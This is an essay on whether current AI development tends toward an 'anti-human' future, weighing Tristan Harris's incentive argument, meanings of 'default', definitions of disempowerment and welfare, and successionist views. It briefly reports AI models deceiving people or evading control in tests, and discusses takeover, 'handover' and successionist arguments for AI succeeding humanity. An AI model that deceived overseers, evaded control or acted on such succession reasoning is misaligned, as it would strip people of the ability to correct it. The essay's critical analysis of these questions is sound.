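# Is the Default Path of AI Development Anti-Human, and Can "Anti-Human" Serve as a Policy Test?

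## The claim, and what "default" means in it

Some campaigners use "anti-human" to describe the future they expect if companies and governments go on developing artificial intelligence as they do now. One of the most prominent is Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit, and became widely known through the social media documentary *The Social Dilemma*. In spring 2026 he appeared in a second documentary, Daniel Roher's *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, and made the claim repeatedly in interviews around its release. He explained it at greatest length in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, an April 2026 episode of the podcast *Making Sense*, hosted by the writer Sam Harris (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

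Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Definitions vary slightly. *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026), a news report on Harris's warnings, defines it as technology that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades but can't do an accountant's job, whereas a general system could move into accounting, law, programming and marketing at about the same time. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers expect AGI to lead to it, because AI research is itself cognitive work, so an AGI could help design a better successor, which could do the same in turn. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, by the physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony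 Aguirre, argues this too, but adds that the step isn't inevitable and that people could still curtail it. Harris's main argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, since AI that could do most office work and never advanced further would probably be enough.

### Harris's argument in outline

The podcast runs to about an hour and a half and wanders a good deal. Put in order, the argument has five premises.

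1. Incentives predict outcomes. Harris quotes the investor Charlie Munger: "If you show me the incentives, I'll show you the outcome." His evidence is social media, where companies that earned money from attention built products that (he says, predictably) shortened attention spans and rewarded outrage.

2. AI companies are racing one another, and so are the United States and China. Each competitor fears that if it holds back it will lose to one that doesn't.

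3. AI will replace human labour more than it assists it, since on Harris's account only the world's wage bill, which he puts at $50 trillion, is big enough to repay what the companies have taken on. Tractors and cash machines each took over one kind of work, and people moved to another. AGI would take over all cognitive work at roughly the same time, if somewhat faster in programming than in social science.

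4. People then lose bargaining power, because employers no longer need their labour, and political power, because governments no longer need their taxes. Harris takes this step from an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who call it the "intelligence curse".

5. The medical and scientific gains arrive anyway: new cancer drugs, new antibiotics, new materials.

He concludes that ordinary people will end up with better medicine but much less say over their own lives, while a handful of owners hold most of the wealth, unless people build political institutions to prevent it.

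The premise about medical gains does not support that conclusion. Harris includes it to answer the most common objection, that AI will cure diseases, by granting that it will. This is easily confused with his other answer to optimists, that an engineered pathogen could make cancer drugs irrelevant and those drugs could not stop it. That answer is about catastrophe, whereas the argument about lost power does not require one and assumes that patients do get their drugs.

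Harris's argument doesn't require anyone to wish harm. A chief executive who would rather go slowly automates because competitors are automating, and a finance minister funds data centres ahead of schools because data centres bring in revenue. Aza Raskin, Harris's co-founder, takes the same view in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, where he asks whether the incentives behind the race are good or bad and leaves open whether AI itself is either. Harris does think that some of the optimists are lying, and that some company leaders have half accepted the end of the world as long as their own company brings it about, but the five premises don't depend on these accusations.

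Harris's argument also doesn't depend on the AI being malicious, or even disobedient. He does cite several cases of AI models deceiving people or evading control during tests and training, as evidence that developers may also fail to control what they build. But Sam Harris points out in the same conversation that this worry is separate from the economic and political ones. Even if a superintelligence did exactly what people wanted, mass unemployment, concentrated wealth and the resulting political instability would still need solving. So a reader who thinks researchers will solve the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) still has most of Harris's argument to answer.

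### How an incentive argument works, and how it fails

To make an incentive argument, one identifies who makes the decisions, works out what each of them gains or loses from each option given what the others do, and combines their likely choices to predict what the group will do, without examining anyone's character. In a race, what the others do is the most important factor, because a company may sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone.

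Aguirre offers a rough version as a checklist. For each harm on a long list, from mass surveillance to the end of human-made culture, he asks whether very capable and autonomous AI would allow it on a previously impossible scale, whether anyone would benefit from what causes it, and whether existing institutions would effectively prevent it. If the answers are yes, yes and no, he considers the harm a big problem.

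The checklist is useful, but its question about institutions covers only those that already exist. Incentive arguments tend to fail here because people can change the incentives. Harris (2024) himself proposed doing so, arguing in *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media* that legal liability could create new incentives for AI businesses. If he is right, any forecast based on today's incentives will be out of date once a liability law passes.

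Competitors can also change their minds about what they stand to lose. By October 2026 Harris was telling Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that the race changes once competitors fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to a rival. Aguirre writes that late in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union came to see that nuclear winter would ruin even an attacker who met no retaliation, and significant arms reductions followed. The missiles and the rivalry were much as before, but the two governments had changed their view of what winning would be worth.

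Harris claims only that people could foresee the direction social media would take. Direction is enough for some purposes, but the argument that lost jobs lead to lost political power also depends on the size and speed of the change. It is safe to predict that companies will try to replace workers, but Munger's maxim can't tell us how many workers will lose their bargaining power or how quickly. Whether governments stop needing their citizens depends on whether that share is a tenth or nine tenths, and whether the change takes five years or fifty.

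Harris deserves credit for warning about social media's business model in 2017, before much of the evidence was in. But that is one case, and researchers still dispute how much of young people's anxiety social media caused. *The Narrow Path*, his TED talk of April 2025 (Harris, 2025), also gives three counterexamples, courses that people might have thought inevitable but that governments changed: nuclear weapons testing, the destruction of the ozone layer, and the heritable editing of human embryos. Someone relying only on Munger's maxim would have wrongly predicted that all three would continue. Harris adds that AI is much harder than any of them. The maxim seems fairly good for predicting what happens when nobody intervenes, but poor for predicting whether anybody will.

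### Forecast and standard

"We are heading to an anti-human future" contains two claims. The first is a forecast about where AI development is going, which could in principle be given a probability and a date. The second is a standard for what would make that future bad.

Two people might both expect that by 2045 AI will do almost all paid work in their country, citizens will live comfortably on state payments, most cancers will be curable, and elections will change very little because the government needs neither its voters' labour nor their taxes. They could still disagree about whether this is a triumph or a defeat, if one judges it by health and income and the other by citizens' influence. Employment data can't settle that disagreement. More data would help if they agreed that loss of influence is the thing to avoid but disagreed about whether it will happen, because one expects new kinds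 of work to appear and the other doesn't.

Harris uses more than one standard for "anti-human". In the podcast, he applies the term or a near equivalent to joblessness, the loss of a political voice, chatbots that harm children, and extinction. The five premises support only the first two, joblessness and disempowerment (people's loss of effective influence over the economy, the state or their own lives).

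Separating the claims matters for policy because the standard can be used without the forecast. A legislator who finds Harris far too gloomy can still ask whether a particular bill would leave people with less say than they have now. Agreement on the standard is also not evidence for the forecast. Harris is encouraged by the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of principles that, by his count, 46 groups from across the political spectrum had signed. The signatories agreed on what they want but could hold any view about how likely they are to get it.

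### Three readings of "default"

In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris speaks of the "anti-human default future". In computing, a default is the setting that applies unless somebody changes it. Unlike with software, it isn't obvious what counts as changing the default for a society's future, and people use the word with at least three baselines in mind.

On the no-new-restraint reading, the default path is what would happen if present incentives stayed the same and nobody added to the laws, treaties and company commitments already in force. Budget offices do something similar when they project a deficit on the assumption that tax law won't change. A claim about this path is conditional, so it can be true even if the condition never holds. "Default path" has this meaning unless otherwise qualified.

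The current-law-and-trends reading assumes that existing laws stay in force and existing trends continue. It gives a different answer because some of those trends are toward restraint. Harris himself reports that countries with a quarter of the world's population have banned social media for under-16s or soon will, and that many US states are moving ahead with laws on chatbot safety. If those trends continue, the default future includes restraints that nobody has enacted yet.

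On the best-forecast reading, the "default" is what will most probably happen, all things considered. That includes society's reactions, such as strikes, lawsuits, elections, treaties, panics after an accident, and any effect of interviews by people like Harris.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines his baseline the most carefully of the three writers. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* he argues that if today's methods of training AI lead directly to powerful enough systems, disaster is likely by default. By "likely" he means better than even odds, and by "by default" he means that developers take no specific countermeasures, an assumption he says later essays will relax. He compares this to asking where a ship is pointing now rather than where it will end up. Unlike Harris, he is worried that AI systems will acquire aims nobody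 intended and take control from humanity to pursue them. But his baseline is an unusually strict form of the no-new-restraint one, since it excludes even the specific precautions that developers might take anyway.

In a later essay, *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky changes the baseline. He assumes that the groups and research fields working on misaligned AI stay at about their present size and influence, and he still sees a nontrivial chance of avoiding a takeover. This is consistent with his earlier claim, because "disaster by default" meant that disaster was more likely than not, not that it was certain.

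Aguirre's baseline is closer to current law and trends. He refers to "our current path" and "present circumstances", by which he means a handful of very large companies racing one another, little meaningful regulation, weakening institutions, and high tension between states. He takes account of existing laws, noting for instance that the European Union's AI Act would not directly prevent anyone from developing or releasing a dangerous system. He expects this path to lead, "with very high likelihood", to some combination of severe social disruption, war between great powers, loss of human control, and a runaway to superintelligence. He often states these predictions flatly ("we will lose control of it"), but they apply only if someone builds AGI under circumstances like today's. He describes a version that might go well, in which developers build AGI carefully and keep it under control, and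 many parties govern it by agreement, but he says this version is not available at present. He recommends not building AGI, which implies that he thinks these outcomes can still be avoided.

Tristan Harris moves between readings of "default", sometimes within a minute. When Sam Harris says that AI could go off the rails, Tristan Harris replies that he wants to change "could" to "will", which sounds like a best forecast, and then adds a condition: "If you just let it run everything right now, it would not end well." In his TED talk, he distinguishes what is "possible" with a new technology from what is "probable", then urges his audience to change the probable path. He is confident about where that path leads but insists that it's not too late to change it. These statements are hard to reconcile on the best-forecast reading, but they are compatible on the no-new-restraint reading, where he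 is predicting what would happen without new restraint and hoping that restraint will come.

The same difficulty is sharper in Raskin's case because he gives a number. Asked whether technology inevitably disappoints once it becomes an industry, he says no, but calls disappointment "the 95% to 99% case". If this is a forecast that accounts for everything, including his own campaign, it leaves the campaign almost no chance of success. It makes more sense as an estimate of what happens when market incentives run unopposed. He doesn't say which he means or how he arrived at the number. Headlines are sometimes more careful, and the one on Angelo's report includes the condition "if left unchecked".

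The Y2K scare, which Sam Harris raises as an awkward precedent, shows that what later evidence can prove about a warning depends on the warning's baseline. Engineers warned that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived, but very little happened, and many people concluded that the fear had been imaginary. The warning was wrong as a best forecast, but it may well have been right about what would happen if nobody repaired the software. Programmers spent years making those repairs, so we can't observe what would have happened without them. Harris wants his own warning to work the same way, by making the danger such common knowledge that people change course. If ordinary people still have plenty of political influence in 2035, his critics will say he was wrong and his supporters will say people heeded him, and the outcome alone won't show which side is right.

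A claim about the default path also needs a date, since over a long enough period someone is bound to intervene. In April 2026, Harris gave people 12 to 24 months to secure their political power, reasoning that after that they would lack the leverage to demand it. This deadline makes the claim bolder and easier to check. But the claim then depends heavily on how fast AI replaces labour, the part of the argument hardest to predict from incentives.

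### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, purely to show how much turns on the reading. Suppose the chance of a bad outcome is 60% if nobody adds new restraints and 20% if somebody does, and suppose new restraints are as likely as not. The overall chance is then

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%.

If "the default is anti-human" means that the bad outcome is more likely than not, the claim is true on the no-new-restraint reading, where the probability is 60%, and false on the best-forecast reading, where it is 40%. These numbers don't settle whether it is true on the reading that extends current law and trends, because that depends on how much restraint is already on the way. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the example and still disagree about whether the claim is true.

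If the chance of restraint is *r*, the overall risk is 60% minus 40% times *r*, which is above one half only when *r* is below 25%. So two people with identical views about AI can disagree about whether a terrible outcome is more likely than not, because one trusts legislatures and the other has little hope for them. Some arguments about where AI is leading probably come from this kind of political disagreement.

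A person deciding whether to impose a restraint should look at the gap between the 60% risk without it and the 20% risk with it, rather than at the 60% or the overall 40% alone. A legislator who votes the restraint down because the overall risk is "only" 40% has made a mistake, since that figure already includes an even chance that legislators like her vote for it.

The gap in outcomes between worlds with restraints and worlds without them measures the effect of the restraints only if those worlds are otherwise alike, and they may not be. Harris fears that governments will wait for an AI equivalent of Chernobyl before they act. If so, the restrained worlds are the ones where AI had already turned out to be dangerous, and comparing outcomes would make restraints look less effective than they are. The bias could also run the other way, because the governments that act early may be the competent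 ones, which would have managed better even without restraints.

The philosopher Toby Ord's well-known estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) has this two-part structure. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, at one in six over the next hundred years, assuming that humanity recognises the danger and takes significant steps against it. He thought the risk would be about twice as high, roughly one in three, under business as usual. Both numbers cover every source of risk, including pandemics and nuclear war. He put the risk from unaligned AI alone at about one in ten. The forum writer MichaelA notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that it is unclear whether this figure includes what Ord calls a slow slide into an AI-controlled future, in which people hand over power a little at a time. Of the AI dangers Ord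 describes, this slide is the closest to the one that concerns Harris.

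## Choosing what "anti-human" means

Harris was encouraged by *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) because people who agree on little else had signed it. The signatories now include 313 organisations, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The preamble warns of a "race to replace" in which machines take over from people as companions and caregivers, then in most jobs and decision-making roles, while power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. It adds that an influential fringe wants to alter or replace humanity itself. A person could easily share one of these concerns but not the others. That helps a coalition, since Bannon and Rice can sign for different reasons, but it makes it harder to decide whether a particular bill is anti-human.

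Most uses of the word fit one of four meanings. A course of AI development is anti-human in the sense of

1. replacement, if it leaves no people, or too few to continue the species, whether or not machines carry on afterwards;
2. disempowerment, if it leaves what people want with less effect on the economy, the state or their own lives than it has today;
3. lost welfare, if it makes people's lives go worse for them than they go today, counting health, safety, income and happiness together;
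4. damaged human life, if it leaves people with poorer relationships, less skill and judgement of their own, or less dignity than they have today.

Comparing with today keeps the definitions short. A legislator choosing between two bills should compare each bill's likely result with the other's instead.

### What each meaning covers and misses

Replacement here means replacing the species, so a firm that swaps its clerks for software isn't replacing humanity, though it may be adding to disempowerment. The people who most often have replacement in mind are critics of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to succeed humanity. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system.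 *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Émile Torres, 2026) notes that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace us. Musk has also said for years that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", according to an Axios story that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*. That remark predicts disempowerment rather than replacement, since people would still be alive.

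Replacement is the easiest of the four to apply, and most people already agree that extinction is bad. But it leaves out nearly everything Harris worries about. The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes AIs with just enough regard for humanity to keep it alive, much as people might spare a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so were safe and took few resources. Humanity could then survive indefinitely but never run anything again. The definition also covers at least one case that it arguably shouldn't. If people freely altered themselves over many centuries until their descendants were no longer human, the species would be gone, but nobody would have forced the change on them.

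Harris mainly warns against disempowerment, and some of the companies he criticises now use the same standard. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published in November 2026, commits the company to maximising "human empowerment". They give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their colleague Dean Ball told a Harvard audience that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will take over the running of companies and governments. He said people hold this view because they think the takeover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also denies wanting AI to take charge. In *Dario Amodei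 disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) says he thinks Amodei's writings suggest otherwise, while Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. So the leaders of rival companies accept the standard, at least in public, and the argument is over whether their plans meet it.

An advantage of defining "anti-human" as disempowerment is that people can apply the definition without first agreeing on what a good life is. However, it counts delegation as a loss of influence. Voters have less effect on interest rates when a central bank is independent, and passengers have no say in how a pilot lands the plane. These losses are small and most people are glad of them, partly because a legislature can take back the central bank's powers. The definition also doesn't count harm that people choose for themselves.

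Anyone who answers Harris by citing cures for cancer is defining "anti-human" in terms of welfare. Of the four definitions, this one has the best data, and a policy that leaves people sicker and poorer needs a very strong justification. But bad harvests and ill-judged taxes also lower welfare, so under this definition "anti-human" is almost just a dramatic word for "bad". The definition also doesn't cover people who have become powerless but are still comfortable.

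The fullest statement of the remaining meaning is *Preserving What Makes Us Human*, from the Center for Humane Technology, which Harris co-founded. The Center's panel of experts in law, technology and philosophy met in April 2026 and examined relationships, cognitive capacities, inner worlds, identities, and work. They argue that friction, the effort and discomfort that worthwhile things demand, is part of what makes those things worthwhile, and that policy should protect processes as well as outcomes. Jack Despain Zhou's *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) gives a small example. A friend of his asked the AI model Claude to improve the best computer-assisted run through the video game *Pokémon Blue*, which the friend had never attempted, and had a world record within a couple of days. The outcome is a faster run, but someone who cares about the process will ask what the friend learned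 and what the record is now worth to the hobbyists who used to compete for it.

This meaning covers harms that hardly show up in income or voting figures, such as a teenager who confides only in a chatbot. But it also covers far too much, including the pocket calculator, which made people somewhat worse at arithmetic. Caring for a dying parent and filling in a tax return both involve friction, and the principle that friction matters gives a regulator no way to decide which to protect. The panel's recommendations are easier to apply than its philosophy because they name particular practices. For instance, they would prohibit deceptive designs that make software seem human and stop companies from copying a person's identity without consent. The panel's recommendation that AI should augment work and not replace it resembles Harris's, but the panel wants to protect work because it gives life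 purpose, whereas Harris wants to protect the bargaining power that comes with it. A network of amateur workshops, for example, might restore that sense of purpose without giving people back any bargaining power.

### Two imagined futures

In the guardian future, a benevolent AI rules. Nobody is poor, most diseases are gone, and people live long lives among friends. There are no elections. The AI listens to complaints and then does what is best for everyone. It is never wrong about what that is, and nobody can remove it.

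In the self-rule future, AI is still a tool, and every adult has at least as much say as today. Voters use their say to cut hospital budgets and start two wars, both of which they lose. They die eight years younger than people do now, but they don't vote differently at the next election, though they could.

| Meaning | Guardian future | Self-rule future |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Not anti-human | Not anti-human |
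| Disempowerment | Anti-human | Not anti-human |
| Lost welfare | Not anti-human | Anti-human |
| Damaged human life | Anti-human for judgement and skill; friendships may be fine | Mostly not anti-human |

Defining "anti-human" as disempowerment gives the opposite answer from defining it as lost welfare in both columns, so a group that uses the term for both will eventually have to choose one definition.

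Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles regard something like the guardian future as one of the better outcomes, and call it "handover". One man who builds AI at a large company told her that he wouldn't prefer it, but that he saw no alternative after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying. Williams cites her estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. That estimate should be treated as rough, since she had moved to the city three weeks before she wrote. She is more careful about the forecast itself, and warns that being close to a technology doesn't help much in predicting its effects.

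Teslo makes two kinds of objection, and only one applies to the guardian future as described. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom she quotes, would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts anyone could establish this. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) adds her point that nobody could count on the alignment lasting, either. Both objections are about risk, and they don't apply to the guardian future because it stipulates a ruler that is benevolent and never wrong.

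Teslo's other objections still apply under this stipulation. She can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another, and thinks even their relationships are in doubt. She therefore considers comfort without self-determination a loss, even if the comfort is real.

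The economist Jakub Growiec, writing in January 2026 about visions of a "good future" under superintelligence, is less sure that the change would be for the worse. He allows that it might eventually prove beneficial, and asks what goals the AI would need for that. He also suggests that people might lose control almost imperceptibly. An AI might at first let them decide whatever mattered least to its goals, and narrow the range later. This would make disempowerment harder to detect than it is in the bare guardian story. People might vote on school timetables and the design of parks and feel self-governing, while the AI settled every question that affected its goals. Applying the definition therefore requires asking who decides which questions come to a vote.

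### The case for welfare alone

Some philosophers deny that control has any value of its own. Richard Arneson, in "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004), points out that a vote is a share of power over other people, and argues that nobody has a right to such power unless giving it to them produces better results than the alternatives. On his view, if some other arrangement reliably protected people's basic interests better than elections do, it would have the stronger claim to rule. Sarah Conly makes a similar case about private life in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people often choose badly by their own standards, and that a law that stops them smoking can serve their goals better than leaving them alone.

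This view creates a dilemma for Teslo when applied to the guardian future. If its inhabitants feel bored or humiliated, their lives are going badly, and a truly benevolent ruler would notice and give back whatever decisions they needed to feel otherwise. If nobody minds losing control, it is hard to name a person for whom the loss is bad. In both cases, welfare seems to account for everything that matters about control.

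John Stuart Mill considered nearly the same case in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), with a wise and well-meaning despot in place of the AI. He asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" and answered that people with no part in public decisions would lose the capacity to think about them. A defender of welfare can accept this and count the lost capacity as a loss of welfare if it makes people's lives worse. In that case, Mill is disputing only what welfare consists of.

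The political theorist Philip Pettit's reply is harder for Arneson's side to accommodate. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that the slave of a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and the slave lives by his permission. On this view the relationship itself is wrong, so better treatment doesn't fix it. Arneson's side can answer that the kindly master troubles us because he might turn cruel, and that the guardian, by stipulation, never will, but by this point both sides are relying mostly on intuition.

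Policymakers don't have to settle this question, because no real AI will be guaranteed to be benevolent. If an AI ruler might not be benevolent, even people who care only about welfare have a reason to care about control.

### Why reversibility is a strong candidate for first place

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general argument in 1974, for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. If a choice is permanent and better information is coming, keeping the other option open has a value of its own, even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

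Invented numbers show how this applies to handover. Let human rule be worth 60, rule by a benevolent AI 100, and rule by an AI that turns out badly 0. Suppose people are 80% sure that the AI on offer is benevolent. A permanent handover is worth

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80,

which beats 60, so a person who cares only about welfare should accept it. If people can cancel the handover, and would spot a bad AI before it did much damage, the value rises to

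0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92.

The power to cancel is worth 12, although the calculation gives control no value in itself.

People might also cancel by mistake. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who thinks that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future, discussed this on the podcast of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He and his host considered whether people should be able to take control back or should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to stop himself acting on a temptation he foresaw. In the example, if people wrongly dismiss a benevolent AI with probability *q*, they lose 0.8 × *q* × 40, or 32*q*. If *q* is above 37.5%, that loss is bigger than the 12 points they gained, and giving up the power to cancel looks better. But people who would dismiss a good ruler more than a third of the time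 are poor judges of AI rulers, so they should hardly be 80% sure that an AI is benevolent in the first place.

Adelstein mainly fears lock-in, a state of affairs that people can no longer reverse. An essay in Forethought's newsletter likewise argues for handing control to AIs that reflect deeply on morality, since AIs built to preserve the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans might preserve serious errors. That worry is reasonable, and a rule against irreversible steps would also address it, because it would forbid both people alive now and AIs from permanently fixing current human values. Teslo and Adelstein disagree about who should be in charge, but both have reason to want decisions to remain open to correction.

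A legal right to cancel isn't enough to make a step reversible. A commenter on the forum post *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* observes that people could take control back only if human institutions had stayed in place, and that even this would probably not suffice, because the larger risk is atrophy. A parliament that had not written a budget in forty years might still have the authority to write one but no members who knew how. A usable definition of reversibility therefore has to be about ability. A step is reversible if people who came to regret it could undo it, with losses they could bear, by means they would still have even if the AI or its owners objected. Lost skills on their own seemed too broad a ground for calling anything anti-human, but by this test they matter a great deal when people would need them to take over again.

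Delay can also do permanent harm, since a patient who dies in 2031 can't be saved by a drug that was delayed until 2036. Reversibility therefore has to mean that a society can still change course, which it can after a delay. The deaths still count against caution, as a loss of welfare.

The standard may also be very demanding. Mowshowitz dislikes handover but says that every alternative he has seen, apart from not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, a standard that puts reversibility first rules out superintelligence for now.

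### One meaning, all four, or a ranking

Using only one meaning of "anti-human" is simple, but each meaning gives strange results in some cases. If the term meant only disempowerment, letting an AI direct the response to an epidemic for six months would be anti-human even if it saved a million lives and then returned control to people.

Requiring all four at once makes the definition too narrow. Little short of extinction would count as anti-human, and neither imagined future would. One could instead call a policy pro-human only if it does no damage on any of the four, but then the calculator would fail along with both futures.

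A ranked list avoids some of this. John Rawls ranked his principles of justice so that basic liberties came first, and a society could not trade them for higher incomes. But under a strict ranking, a trivial loss at the top outweighs an enormous gain lower down. If influence ranked first, a hospital could not let software set its rota when doing so took a vote away from the staff committee, however many patients benefited.

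The most workable ranking seems to be one that gives strict priority only to people's ability to change course. A policy that takes this ability away is anti-human. For any other policy, the legislator weighs the effects on influence, welfare, and human skills and relationships against one another, as in ordinary politics, and says which of them the complaint is about. Extinction fails the strict test automatically, and the guardian future fails because nobody can remove the guardian. If a referendum every ten years could dismiss the guardian, and people had kept the skills to govern without it, the verdict would be much less clear, which seems right. Voters in the self-rule future have governed themselves badly but can still change course, so that future passes unless one of the wars destroys the society that started it.

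### Which humans

OpenAI's statement has "people" remaining in control, which would be true even if only ten people had it. If the owners of a few AI companies gained all the influence that everybody else lost, total and average human influence over events might not change. The average is therefore the wrong measure of disempowerment. A better test is whether a change in what most people want would still change what happens. That test also needs a supplement, because a majority can keep its own influence while using AI to strip a minority of theirs.

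Defining "anti-human" in terms of welfare requires choosing between measures that often disagree. Suppose a hundred people each earn $30,000, and AI raises the incomes of seventy of them to $45,000 while cutting those of the other thirty to $20,000. Average income rises by a quarter, to $37,500, and a clear majority is better off. But the change fails Rawls's test, which gives priority to the worst off. A legislator can reasonably hold either view, but readers can't see the disagreement if a report gives only the average.

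Future generations can't vote, and nobody knows what they will want. Adding up all their interests equally might justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now, because there could be so many of them. It is safer to treat their interest as a limit on which options people alive now may eliminate. EconoTimes reports Teslo's argument that a permanent transfer of authority would prevent later generations from shaping their own choices. This would be true even if everyone alive at the time had voted for the transfer.

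Living people outside the country that writes the rules have a similar problem. An American law could preserve the influence of American voters and workers while leaving Kenyans dependent on systems they can't vote on or switch off. The law would be pro-American, but whether it was also pro-human would depend on what Kenyans could do about it.

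## Whether the standard should favour humans over other minds

Asking which humans count assumes that only humans count. Successionists, who would accept AI as humanity's successor, reject this assumption and would call a legal test against anti-human AI prejudiced. Few people share their view, but some who do are prominent in AI, and the charge of prejudice needs an answer.

### The case for succession

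Richard Sutton is probably the most eminent successionist. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on training software through rewards. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. He argued that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can arrange how the world develops. He also expects researchers to eventually work out how intelligence works and to go beyond the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton allows that these beings might be augmented humans.

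This forecast could be correct even if succession would be terrible. Sutton argues separately for welcoming succession. He says the universe went from dust to stars and from planets to life, and is now moving from life that copies itself to minds that other minds design. In his view, people can choose to be horrified by AIs or to see them as "our offspring" and celebrate what they achieve. He calls the current situation "pretty bad" and humanity's record "far from perfect", and he warns against feeling entitled to a good future because "we are here first". The abstract of his lecture *The future of AI* (2026) recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

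Daniel Faggella is more selective about the successor. On his podcast, which includes an episode with Sutton called *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, he asks what comes "after man" and how to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. He dismisses permanent human rule as an "eternal hominid kingdom". An AI that killed everyone and then did nothing of value would be a disaster by his standard too.

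Both men rely on the plausible premise that value lies in minds and not in a species. Most people who object to torturing a dog object because of what the dog feels. If people matter because they feel, think and love, a machine that did the same would seem to matter too. Anyone who disagrees risks being accused of speciesism, a term the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer compared discounting a being's interests because of its species to discounting them because of race. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called attempts to protect humanity from AI "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense" (*Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Jacobin, 2024).

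Singer's argument supports giving equal weight to equal interests, but it doesn't justify succession. A farmer could give a cow's pain full weight without agreeing that cattle should replace people. The case for succession also needs the claim that beings with more of what matters should replace beings with less. A utilitarian who wants to maximise total wellbeing has a reason to accept that claim, but most other people don't.

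### What the critics reply

One reply is that people may favour their own kind without proving that it is the best kind. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery compares succession to chimps raising llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She thinks the chimps' own evolution into humans was different because the humans were their descendants. In *There are two moral worldviews*, she declines to derive her wish for descendants from any impartial theory, but she expects that most people share it and hopes to work with them.

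Appealing to a preference for humans is honest and probably sufficient for politics, where people defend their interests all the time. But it won't persuade someone who lacks the preference, and it can justify too much, since nationalists and racists also favour their own kind. Dan Hendrycks, director of the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, faces the same difficulty in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He recommends Eigenism, a theory on which each person weights others' wellbeing by how closely connected those others are to them. A commenter in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* objects that people often feel closer to their own sex or race, and adds that the theory's founding paper gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

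In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to justify siding with humans without appealing to partiality. He imagines a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with the humans, and asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks siding with the humans is justified because the aliens would violate basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't use force.

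The example is a good argument against forced replacement but barely applies to peaceful replacement. Suppose the aliens bought land at fair prices, ran better businesses and had more children, until after three centuries hardly any humans remained. This could happen without violating anyone's rights, yet many people would still feel that something had gone badly wrong. Explaining that feeling probably requires a return to partiality or an appeal to the loss of control.

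Alexander also replies that nobody knows how to tell what kind of successor we would get. In his optimistic story, which is the one successionists want, AIs argue about philosophy, put up monuments and remember humans fondly. In his pessimistic one, a machine with no inner life turns the galaxy into paperclips. Consciousness may come with any sufficiently capable information processing, or with only a few kinds, and Alexander notes that existing AIs have nothing resembling the brain waves that accompany it in humans. He also asks whether AIs would be separate individuals or more like a hive, and whether they would care about art once developers had optimised them for a goal. He expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between the two stories, and says that the AIs he would trust with the future "won't appear by default". This should especially worry a successionist who accepts the premise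 about minds, because on that premise, handing the universe to machines that feel nothing would destroy everything of value.

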